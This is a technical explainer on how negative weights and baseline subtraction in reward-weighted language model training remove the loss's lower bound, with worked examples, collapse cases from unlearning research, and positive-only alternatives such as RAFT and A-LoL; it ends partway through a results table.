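# Negative Weights and Unbounded Losses in Reward-Weighted Language Model Training

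## How reward-weighted training works and where negative weights come from

Reward-weighted training adjusts a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. The model, or another one, produces responses to a set of prompts. A scorer, which may be a person, a second model or a program that checks answers, gives each response a number, and training changes the probability of the response according to that number. Developers use this to fit models to human preferences and to improve them in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats these two uses as two of the three main methods of post-training. The third, supervised fine-tuning, uses no scores and is the easiest place to start.

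Good responses pose little difficulty because training makes them more likely. Bad responses are harder to handle because, if the score is negative, training lowers the response's probability and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) no longer has a lower bound. Researchers disagree about what to do with such responses, and much of the disagreement depends on where the negative scores come from.

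### Logits, probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

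The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Researchers call π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The action can be a single token or the entire response. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the entire response as the action, because the reward arrives only once the text is complete.

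Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of –log π(y|x) over prompts paired with responses that somebody considers good. For the response above, the loss is 1.02, and it would fall to zero if the probability rose to 1. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum with one term per token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of one such term with respect to the logits as the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the token that appears in the example. If the example contains the token that the model rates at 0.24, a training step raises that token's logit in proportion to 0.76 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. These changes shrink toward zero as the token's probability approaches 1.

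### The signed objective

Reinforcement learning on language models departs less from this than its vocabulary suggests. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the popular algorithms to one loop: pick a question, sample several answers from the current model, compute a weight for each answer, and make a supervised update in which each answer counts according to its weight. The corresponding loss is

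L = –E[w · log π(y|x)],

where E denotes the average over the training data and *w* is the weight of the response. This is the signed objective, so called because *w* may be positive or negative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, write it in nearly the same form with the reward itself as the weight, and present supervised fine-tuning as the case in which every weight is positive and equal.

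A weight of 2 makes a response count double, and a weight of 0 removes it. A negative weight reverses the direction of the update, and a response with a negative weight is called a negative sample. In the three-token example, a weight of –1 pushes the chosen token's logit down in proportion to 0.76 and the other two up in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. The weight multiplies the log-probability of the entire response, so it applies to every token. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the last step, a negative weight also penalizes the nine correct steps.

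Such terms also occur outside reward-weighted training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds them in machine unlearning, which suppresses harmful or copyrighted text, and in preference optimization, which penalizes the response a human judge rejected.

The effect of a training step depends on which model generated the responses. That model is called the behavior policy, usually written μ. Training is on-policy when μ is the current model and off-policy when μ is a different model or an older version of the same one. In on-policy training with the reward as the weight, a step on the signed objective is on average a step toward higher expected reward. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The equivalence fails when training is off-policy. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) state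 in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that their training objective does not coincide with the expected reward they want to maximize.

Developers train off-policy anyway, for practical reasons. Strictly on-policy training must discard each response after a single update, and Arnal and colleagues point out that a reward can take minutes or even hours to arrive when the task involves running code or waiting for human feedback. The standard correction for off-policy data multiplies each sample by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). But this ratio is a product over all the tokens, so its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the response. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, consider this problem serious enough to set the correction aside for language models.

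### Scorers and baselines

Negative weights arise most directly when the scorer assigns negative rewards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and –1 for an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues use +1.0 for success and –0.2 for failure, so that successes dominate. Weighted-REINFORCE, described in *AGPO* (2026), keeps the –1 for incorrect answers but gives correct ones an adjustable reward, λ.

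Negative weights also arise when every reward is zero or above, because most algorithms subtract a baseline *b* from each reward *r* and use the difference, *r* – *b*, as the weight. This difference is called the advantage. (In classical reinforcement learning, "advantage" means the value of an action relative to the average action in the same state; the literature on language models uses the word for almost any weight.) The baseline is usually there to reduce noise. If all rewards lie between 0.8 and 1, training strongly reinforces every sampled response, and chance in the sampling hides the small differences in quality. Subtracting 0.9 leaves weights between –0.1 and 0.1, which reflect only those differences.

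For example, a prompt asks for a short program, and the reward is the share of ten tests that the program passes. The model produces four answers: A passes all ten tests, B four, C three and D one. No reward is negative, but the weights depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | A (reward 1.0) | B (0.4) | C (0.3) | D (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Lowest reward (0.1) | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
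| Median (0.35) | +0.65 | +0.05 | –0.05 | –0.25 |
| Mean (0.45) | +0.55 | –0.05 | –0.15 | –0.35 |
| Highest reward (1.0) | 0 | –0.6 | –0.7 | –0.9 |

With no baseline, training raises the probability of all four answers, including one that fails nine tests out of ten. With the highest reward as the baseline, the one correct program gets zero weight and the other three get negative weights. Answer B is a positive sample under the median and a negative one under the mean. The sign of its weight also depends on the rewards of the other answers sampled with it. If A had passed only two tests, the mean would have been 0.25 and B would have had a weight of +0.15.

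All of these baselines are used, except perhaps the two extremes. *Back to Basics* recommends a moving average of all the rewards seen so far in training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), among the most widely used algorithms, samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Its original version also divides by the standard deviation. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the mean reward of the other answers instead, which for a group of four gives the same weights as subtracting the group mean and multiplying by 4/3. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tabulates more than two dozen such weighting rules.

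In the common case, an answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). If a share *p* of the group is right, subtracting the mean reward gives each right answer a weight of 1 – *p* and each wrong answer a weight of –*p*. When one answer in four is right, it gets +0.75 and each wrong answer gets –0.25. When three in four are right, the one wrong answer gets –0.75. Mean subtraction therefore penalizes each wrong answer most when mistakes are rare. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. The two sources of negative weights, negative rewards and baseline subtraction, are closely related here, because rewards of +1 and –1 have the same effect, up to a factor of two, as rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of 0.5.

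Some methods sidestep the matter by using the exponential of the advantage as the weight, which is always positive.

### Why the baseline matters more for old data

In on-policy training, a fixed baseline *b* has no effect on the average update. It contributes *b* times the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, which is the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Subtracting the lowest possible reward therefore avoids negative weights and leaves the average update unchanged, though it adds noise. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses this shift but warns that it may be harmful for data from an earlier policy.

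Le Roux and colleagues show that on off-policy data, a constant baseline acts as a KL divergence term. A positive baseline drives the model π away from the behavior policy μ, and a negative one holds it close. Both effects vanish only when π and μ are the same. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(μ‖π) is the average of log(μ/π) over responses drawn from μ. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows without limit as π's probability for a response that μ produces approaches zero. If μ gives two answers equal probability and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51.

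The baseline also decides how much the good and bad samples count relative to each other. With rewards of +1 and –1 and a baseline *c* between those values, a correct answer has a weight of 1 – c and an incorrect one a penalty of 1 + c. Le Roux and colleagues express this as an effective proportion of positive examples,

p̃ = p(1 – c) / (1 + (1 – 2p)c),

where *p* is the actual proportion in the data. For a dataset that is half correct, a baseline of –0.8 produces an effective proportion of 90%, and a baseline of +0.8 one of 10%, without the addition or removal of a single example. At the extremes one kind of sample drops out altogether. Arnal and colleagues give the equivalent for rewards of 0 and 1: a baseline of 0 amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the successes, and a baseline of 1 means learning from the failures only. A choice that on-policy training treats as a device against noise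 is, off-policy, a choice of what the model learns.

### Pass@k and the four positions

These choices affect more than accuracy, and researchers often report Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves the same half of a set of problems has a Pass@k of 50% however many answers are sampled. A model that has an even chance on each problem at every attempt also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@8 is 99.6%. Decugis and colleagues therefore use Pass@100 as a measure of diversity. Le Roux and colleagues estimated Pass@k on grade-school mathematics problems by generating 64 answers per question, drawing *k* of them at random without replacement, and averaging the result over 100 repetitions.

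Researchers take four main approaches to negative samples. Some discard them and fine-tune on the rest. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this with every response whose advantage is below zero. Others keep negative samples but bound the penalty. For instance, *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a taper, a factor that shrinks the penalty on a response as the response becomes improbable. A third approach leaves the penalty unchanged and outweighs it with imitation, either by lowering the baseline or by adding a term that keeps the model close to the responses in its data. Finally, researchers who attribute the problem to stale data penalize only fresh samples, drawn from the current model.

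## Why a negative weight removes the floor of the loss

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Supervised fine-tuning moves probabilities toward 1, so its loss can't go below zero. A negative weight moves them toward 0 instead, which leaves the loss with no minimum. A model can still train on such a loss for a long time without visible damage.

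### The proof

A response with weight *w* contributes –w · log π to the signed objective. Since π is at most 1, log π is never above zero, so the contribution is at least zero when *w* is positive. When *w* is negative, the contribution equals |w| · log π, which goes to minus infinity as π goes to 0. With a weight of –1, the contribution is –2.3 at a probability of 0.1, –4.6 at 0.01 and –6.9 at 0.001, and each further tenfold cut in the probability lowers the loss by another 2.3. By contrast, a response with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.99 can lower the loss by only another 0.01.

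The full loss averages many such contributions, and in principle the others could rise as fast as this one falls. Liu and colleagues rule this out in the proof of their Theorem 3.2. They construct a sequence of parameter settings along which the probability of one negative sample shrinks to zero, and they spread the freed probability over the other responses so that every other sample's probability stays above a fixed positive number. The other contributions therefore stay bounded, while the negative sample's contribution takes the full loss to minus infinity. The proof assumes that the model is expressive enough to reach these settings. This is exactly true of a softmax with freely adjustable logits, where training can lower one logit without changing the others, but only approximately true of a neural network, because the parameters that change one response also change others.

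A single negative sample removes the floor of the loss unless the same response also appears with a positive weight at least as large. If a dataset contains an answer twice, with weights of +1 and –0.4, the weights add up to +0.6 and the floor remains, but exact duplicates are rare among long answers. Subtracting a group's mean reward produces a training signal only when the rewards differ, and then at least one answer falls below the mean and gets a negative weight. The loss therefore has no floor unless the algorithm limits the update in some other way.

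### Probability and logit gradients

Theorem 3.2 also covers the gradient. The derivative of –w · log π with respect to π is –w/π, and its size goes to infinity as π goes to 0. Liu and colleagues infer that gradients become more unstable as the model gets better at suppressing a bad response. They say this leads to numerical overflow and destroys what the model learned from good data. They use this argument to justify replacing the logarithm for negative samples, but their experiments don't include the unmodified loss. *BAPO* (2025), which proposes a method for stabilizing off-policy training, similarly warns that improbable negative tokens may cause the gradient to explode.

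The derivative is correct, but training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, which act on the probabilities through the logits. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is π(1 – π), which shrinks as fast as 1/π grows. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the logit is

(–w/π) · π(1 – π) = –w(1 – π).

The π in the denominator cancels. For a weight of –1, the quantities compare as follows.

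| Probability | Loss | Gradient with respect to the probability | Gradient with respect to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | –0.69 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | –2.30 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | –6.91 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | –13.82 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Huo and colleagues prove this result in their Proposition 4.1 and show that the gradient over all the logits together is also bounded. For a weight of –1, its length is at most √2. A long response contributes one such bounded term for each token. Overflow is also less of a risk than the formula suggests, because standard software computes log-probabilities directly from the logits and never divides by π.

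With respect to the logits, the gradient on a negative sample is bounded, but it does not shrink as training lowers the response's probability. It is close to its maximum when the response is already so improbable that lowering its probability further serves no purpose. For a positive sample, as in supervised fine-tuning, the gradient shrinks as training succeeds.

Updates do explode for the Gaussian policies used in robotics. A robot's action, such as the torque on a joint, is usually continuous, and a Gaussian policy draws it from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that mean is (a – μ)/σ², the difference between the action and the mean divided by the variance. The farther the mean has moved from a bad action, the harder the next update pushes it away. Someone reasoning from robotics would therefore overestimate the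 size of the update in a language model.

Huo and colleagues checked both predictions on trained networks, holding the weights fixed so that only the samples' probability varied. On nine datasets of simulated locomotion, the gradient grew roughly in proportion to the distance. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, the gradient remained substantial for highly improbable wrong answers.

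### Repeated use of one negative sample

A push that does not fade does little harm if training applies it once. Huo and colleagues study the effect of training repeatedly on the same old sample while the model changes. They track the sample's surprisal, –log π, which rises as the response becomes less probable.

Their Theorem 4.2 shows that, with a negative weight, every step raises the surprisal by at least the learning rate times |w| times the squared length of the gradient, and that the length of the gradient never decreases from one step to the next. Both results follow from the fact that surprisal is a convex function of the logits, meaning that its graph curves upward. A step that raises the surprisal therefore leads to a point where the gradient is at least as long, so the next step is at least as large. With a positive weight and a small enough learning rate, training lowers the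 surprisal instead, so the gradient shrinks and the updates weaken.

Theorem 5.4 shows that when nothing opposes the penalty, the log-odds of the penalized token, log(π/(1 – π)), fall at a rate of |w|(1 – π)c, where *c* lies between K/(K – 1) and 2 for a vocabulary of *K* tokens. Once the token is improbable, this rate is nearly constant, so the probability decays exponentially. With a weight of –1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds then drop by between 0.1 and 0.2 per step, and the probability shrinks tenfold every 12 to 23 steps.

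A Gaussian policy trained the same way diverges much faster than a language model, because each step multiplies its distance from the bad action by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1, the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. In a language model, each step adds to the logit gap instead of multiplying it.

These theorems apply to the logits. A deep network's surprisal is not convex in its parameters, so for actual training runs the theorems describe a tendency but don't guarantee it.

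### An unbounded loss without a collapse

A small calculation shows how little an unbounded loss may do to a model. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with weights of +2, +1 and –0.5. The loss, written as a sum, is

L = –2 log π(A) – log π(B) + 0.5 log π(C).

If A gets 70% of the probability that C does not have and B gets 30%, the loss falls as C becomes less probable.

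| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.6993 | 0.2997 | 0.001 | –1.53 |
| 0.6999993 | 0.2999997 | 0.000001 | –4.99 |

Gradient descent with a free logit for each response produces this pattern. It changes each logit at a rate of w – 2.5π, where 2.5 is the sum of the three weights. The logits would all stop changing only if A had a probability of 0.8, B of 0.4 and C of –0.2. These add up to 1, but a probability cannot be negative, so the logits never stop changing. Huo and colleagues prove more generally, in their Theorem 4.3, that no finite equilibrium exists when the balance point lies outside the set of possible probability distributions.

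The difference between the logits of A and B nevertheless settles. It changes at a rate of 1 – 2.5(π(A) – π(B)), which is zero when A's probability exceeds B's by 0.4. Once C's probability is negligible, the other two must sum to 1, so A settles at 0.7 and B at 0.3. From then on, the logits of A and B each rise at a rate of 0.25 while C's falls at a rate of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, C's probability takes about 92 steps to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. Over those steps the loss drops by almost 3.5, but the probabilities of A and B change by less than 0.001, which is too little to notice when sampling from the model.

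So a loss with no floor does not by itself mean that the model's outputs break down. The penalty still shifts them slightly. Without C in the data, A and B would settle at probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but penalizing C raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which favors A slightly over B.

### What a collapse looks like

The best-documented collapses come from machine unlearning. Gradient ascent, a common early method, reverses supervised fine-tuning on the text to be forgotten. It is the signed objective with every weight set to –1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on a dataset of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They first trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat language model on all 200, then applied gradient ascent to the data for 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

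The researchers tracked two scores. Model utility covers general ability and real-world knowledge. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the unwanted authors, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. In the 5% runs, utility quickly dropped to zero, while forget quality improved briefly and then fell too. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on real-world questions, rose steeply, after which the model produced gibberish. In the 1% runs, which used only 40 question-answer pairs, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply.

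Zhang and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a gradient that does not shrink as the model forgets an example. In a simple classifier, an already forgotten example still contributes a gradient of constant size. Their Theorem 2 shows that the parameters of a logistic regression trained this way move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Under the alternative loss they propose, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

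Gradient ascent on its own is an extreme case, since the data contain no positive samples, but adding some is evidently not always enough. The researchers also ran it with a retain loss, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the data that the model should remember. Forget quality still declined, and the KL divergence, here measured on the text to be forgotten, still grew explosively. A small classification experiment with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain showed a similar problem. With or without the retain loss, gradient ascent achieved the desired forgetting there, but the model's predictions on the retained examples drifted ever further from the correct ones.

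### From an unbounded loss to a collapse

The three-response model still works despite the negative weight because each response has its own logit. In a neural network, however, all prompts share the same parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' classifier, the logit of a class is the inner product of a weight vector and the input *x*. Each step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example subtracts a multiple of *x* from the penalized class's weight vector, which changes that class's logit for every other input *x′* in proportion to the overlap between *x* and *x′*. Penalizing a word after one prompt in a language model can therefore make it less likely after many similar prompts. Bad answers consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so much of the language that training suppresses is also needed for good answers.

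*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) provides evidence of a milder form of this damage. It reports that negative gradients tend to reinforce tokens that are already likely, whether or not they are correct, including in on-policy training. In one experiment, the model could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. The model remained fluent, but its solutions in code became steadily rarer during training, and reasoning in words, which was more accurate at the start, dominated by the end.

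The danger increases with the weight of the negative samples. In the three-response example, a larger penalty on C changes the probabilities at which A and B settle.

| Weight of C | Final probability of A | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| –0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| –1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| –1.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| –2 or lower | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Although B has a weight of +1 in every row and the positive weights still add up to 3, training drives B's probability to zero once the penalty on C reaches 2. The responses share no parameters, so the large penalty alone harms a good response.

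Such an imbalance can remain even after subtracting the group's mean reward, because the weights then add up to zero over responses, not tokens, and wrong answers are often longer. Suppose that one answer in four is right, so that the weights are again +0.75 and –0.25, and that the right answer has 200 tokens while each wrong one has 600. If the loss sums over tokens, the positive weights add up to 150 and the negative weights to –450. *BAPO* reports this kind of imbalance in actual training, where positive samples were a minority both in number and in their contribution to the loss. It gives the explanation that models write longer answers to difficult questions and, early in training, get most of those questions wrong.

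*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) connects the imbalance to collapse in search agents, models that look up information over several steps before they answer. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, and the agents' language degraded. The paper suggests, plausibly, that training repeatedly penalized well-formed text that ended in a wrong answer and had too few positive samples to keep the model's language coherent. But the evidence is a correlation, and the direction of cause is less certain because a model that is breaking down also gets more answers wrong, which produces more negative samples.

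Old data add to the problem because training can reuse a response long after the model has stopped producing it, whereas fresh samples would almost never include it. Huo and colleagues tested the effect of such remote samples in an artificial environment with a Gaussian policy, using 20 random seeds. Removing or capping the distant negative samples eliminated the collapses, while removing those close to the policy's current behavior left the collapses largely unchanged. This controlled intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a setting where the gradient does grow with distance.

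In language models the damage may be less direct. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines negative tokens whose probability has fallen below about one ten-thousandth of what it was under the behavior policy. These tokens are an early warning of collapse, but excluding only them from the update did not prevent it. The algorithm multiplies each token's update by its probability ratio, so these tokens were already contributing very little. The paper attributes the main damage to later tokens in the same response, which training continues to update even though the current model would hardly ever write the opening that precedes them.

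Several other findings caution against blaming every collapse on the missing floor:

- *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a collapse of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics when the data lagged ten steps behind the model. The suspected cause is high variance, with a few samples dominating each update.
- *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports stable training after leaving out all samples that the model already considers likely. When the experimenters left out only the likely samples with positive advantages and kept the negative ones, training still collapsed. A likely negative sample is nowhere near the bottomless end of the logarithm.
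- *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) covers models trained to write code from a fixed dataset, using a leave-one-out baseline. DeepSeek 1.3B roughly kept its performance when the variance of its log-probabilities stayed low, but collapsed when the variance was high, for example at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The last case is perhaps the most instructive, because the objective was the same in the stable and unstable runs. Without a floor on the loss, the model can drift indefinitely, but how fast it drifts and what the drift damages depend on the learning rate, the data and the network.

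### What early stopping and gradient clipping hide

Many training runs with negative weights end before anything goes wrong, which can make the objective look sounder than it is. Stopping a little later changes little when a loss has a minimum, but without one the number of steps becomes part of the objective. In the three-response example, the weights do not determine C's final probability, which depends entirely on when training ends. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent often needs early stopping in practice, but that the right moment to stop varied greatly from case to case, with no discernible pattern. Le Roux and colleagues add that early stopping works by partly ignoring the negative samples, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

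Gradient clipping is a standard safeguard that scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold, often 1. It is meant for exploding gradients, and capping did help in the Gaussian experiment. With a softmax, however, the gradient may never exceed the threshold. In the three-response example, its length settles at about 0.61, so a threshold of 1 would never take effect while the loss falls toward minus infinity.

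In a large network the gradient can still spike, because many samples may push shared parameters in the same direction. Clipping then shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Even this shrinking may have little effect, because language models usually train with Adam or AdamW, which divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If clipping shrinks every gradient by about the same factor, this division largely cancels the effect. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is in practice insensitive to the scale of the loss.

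PPO and GRPO use a different kind of clipping, which stops the update on a sample once its probability has moved too far from its value under the model that produced it. This limits the push on that sample, but according to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, it has little effect on responses outside the training batch, and the harm that training on some problems does to others continues to build up.

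The loss curve is no better as a warning, since it falls smoothly whether or not the drift ruins the model. The probabilities are more informative, because in the gradient-ascent runs the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply before the text turned into gibberish.

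## The case for discarding bad samples

The most direct way to restore the loss's lower bound is to set every negative weight to zero and train on the remaining samples. This positive-only training is stable, its loss has a known optimum, and it limits the harm a faulty scorer can do.

### A floor and a known optimum

Without negative weights, the signed objective cannot fall below zero. Le Roux and colleagues show that it is then a cross-entropy loss whose target is the reward-weighted data distribution, where each response's probability is proportional to its reward times its probability under the behavior policy. The loss is lowest when the model matches this target.

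A bad response does not need a penalty to become improbable if the data contain good responses to the same prompt. In the earlier three-response example, discarding C gives the loss a minimum of 1.91, where A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3. C's probability still goes to zero, because A and B take up all the probability. But the gradient on C's logit is now proportional to C's probability, so it shrinks as C becomes rare.

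Raising the positive-only objective also raises a lower bound on the expected reward, even on off-policy data. The proof uses the fact that *u* is at least 1 + log *u* for any positive number *u*. Let *u* be the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The expected reward is the average of *r* · *u* over responses from μ. When no reward is negative, this is at least the average of *r* · (1 + log *u*), which equals the positive-only objective plus a constant. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof for rewards of 0 and 1, following Qin and Springenberg's *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

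A negative reward reverses the inequality and turns the lower bound into an upper bound, so a high value no longer guarantees a high expected reward. Suppose a response has a reward of –1 and its probability has fallen to a thousandth of its value under μ. Its true contribution to the expected reward is –0.001, so reducing its probability to zero would raise the expected reward by only 0.001. The logarithmic expression puts the contribution at +5.9, and this figure keeps rising as the probability falls further.

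When rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the optimum is the behavior policy restricted to its correct answers. If a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 10% and is otherwise wrong, the optimum gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) defend this optimum as the right target when the behavior policy is the base model, because of all distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. They blame the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning on how the algorithms approach this target. Their experiments in formal theorem proving support the choice of target more than the practice of discarding bad samples, because their method samples from the current model and gives each wrong answer a pseudo-reward of –1.

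### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest positive-only method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also known as RAFT. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers sample several responses to each prompt, keep those with the highest reward (typically the correct ones), and fine-tune the model on them. They can then repeat the process with the updated model. Every weight is 1 or 0, so there is no penalty strength, taper or baseline to tune.

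The method is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, applies it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four reasoning traces per question, and a second model rejects the incoherent or repetitive ones. A fresh copy of the model, initialized from the pre-training checkpoint, then trains on the rest.

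Xiong and colleagues offer the main recent defense of positive-only training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Plain RAFT reached 52.3%. RAFT++, which adds probability ratios and clipping, reached 56.1%, almost level with GRPO at 56.3%. REINFORCE, with a reward of –1 for wrong answers, reached 53.9%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT++ reached 27.6%, GRPO 28.4% and REINFORCE 24.2%.

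Xiong and colleagues then investigated why GRPO beats REINFORCE. Removing prompts the model always answered wrongly improved REINFORCE more than removing those it always answered correctly, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. On an all-wrong prompt, REINFORCE can only penalize answers, whereas GRPO automatically gives the prompt zero weight. So although GRPO keeps negative samples, much of its advantage came from discarding the ones on all-wrong prompts. GRPO also overtook RAFT++ late in training, after the diversity of RAFT++ had dropped, so Xiong and colleagues do not conclude that negative samples are useless.

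### Mislabeled samples

Scorers make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on how training treats low scores. If a program marks "0.5" as wrong because the answer key has "1/2", positive-only training loses one correct example, while a negative weight makes the model less likely to produce that answer and the valid reasoning that led to it.

This problem grows as the model improves. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and one in ten correct ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, the checker rejects 820 of 1,000 answers, and 20 of those (about 2%) are correct. If the model is right 90% of the time, it rejects 190, and 90 of those (47%) are correct. Mean subtraction makes the problem worse because its penalties are largest when rejections are rare.

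Even an accurate checker gives coarse labels if it checks only the final answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the weak results of REINFORCE, which in effect fine-tunes on correct answers and unlearns the rest. They argue that unlearning is less stable than fine-tuning when the labels are coarse.

Discarding does not protect against bad samples that the scorer accepts, such as lucky guesses after faulty reasoning. These get a positive weight under either approach, so developers need additional filters to catch them. The pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, for instance, favors questions on which the retained traces agree.

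### How A-LoL works

Human conversations rarely come with a right answer, so a filter for them needs a cut-off other than correctness. Baheti and colleagues developed Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL) for fixed datasets of this kind. It starts from a reference model trained on the data with supervised fine-tuning. A-LoL treats the whole response as one action, so any classifier that scores finished text can supply the reward.

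The researchers next estimate how well the reference model would do on each prompt. They freeze that model and add a small network, called a value head, that predicts the expected reward from the model's internal representation of the prompt. They train the value head on the reference model's scored answers to the validation prompts. In their main experiment, this took only 280 answers and about ten minutes of training.

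The predicted value then serves as the baseline for each response in the training data. A response with a reward of 0.4 has an advantage of –0.1 if the value head predicts 0.5 for the prompt, but +0.1 on a harder prompt with a predicted value of 0.3. A-LoL removes every response with a negative advantage. The stated reason is that such data "may not help in generalizing beyond" the reference model, which concerns the data's usefulness, not the loss's lack of a lower bound. With a value head trained on 280 answers, some advantages will inevitably have the wrong sign, and here too discarding limits the damage.

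A-LoL then samples the remaining responses in proportion to their advantage, which Baheti and colleagues call priority sampling. The update also multiplies the gradient by the advantage, so a response with twice the advantage has four times the expected influence.

Finally, the update includes an off-policy correction, the importance weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the reference model. A-LoL clips this ratio to between 0.1 and 1.9. Without clipping, the loss soon produced invalid numbers, even though no advantage was negative. But clipping is crude for long responses, because 66% of the ratios were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one. The variant A-LoL sequence uses a separate ratio for each token, and its ratios stay within the limits far more often.

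### The assistant experiment

Baheti and colleagues ran their main test on the Helpful and Harmless Assistant dataset, which has about 143,000 training conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, as the base model and compared 12 methods with three random seeds each. They used one reward model for training and a larger one for the final test.

A-LoL trained only on the replies that human raters preferred, and it discarded about 46,000 of these, roughly a third, because their advantage was negative. A manual check of the 50 lowest-ranked replies found that 26 were offensive or gave malicious advice, two expressed inappropriate opinions, and 22 were merely of poor quality.

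The table below gives the average test-set reward and its variation across seeds. Diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are unique. R-LoL weights replies by their reward without subtracting a value estimate. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Reward | Average length | Diversity |
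|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
| R-LoL | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 | 0.640 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 | 0.503 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 | 0.546 |

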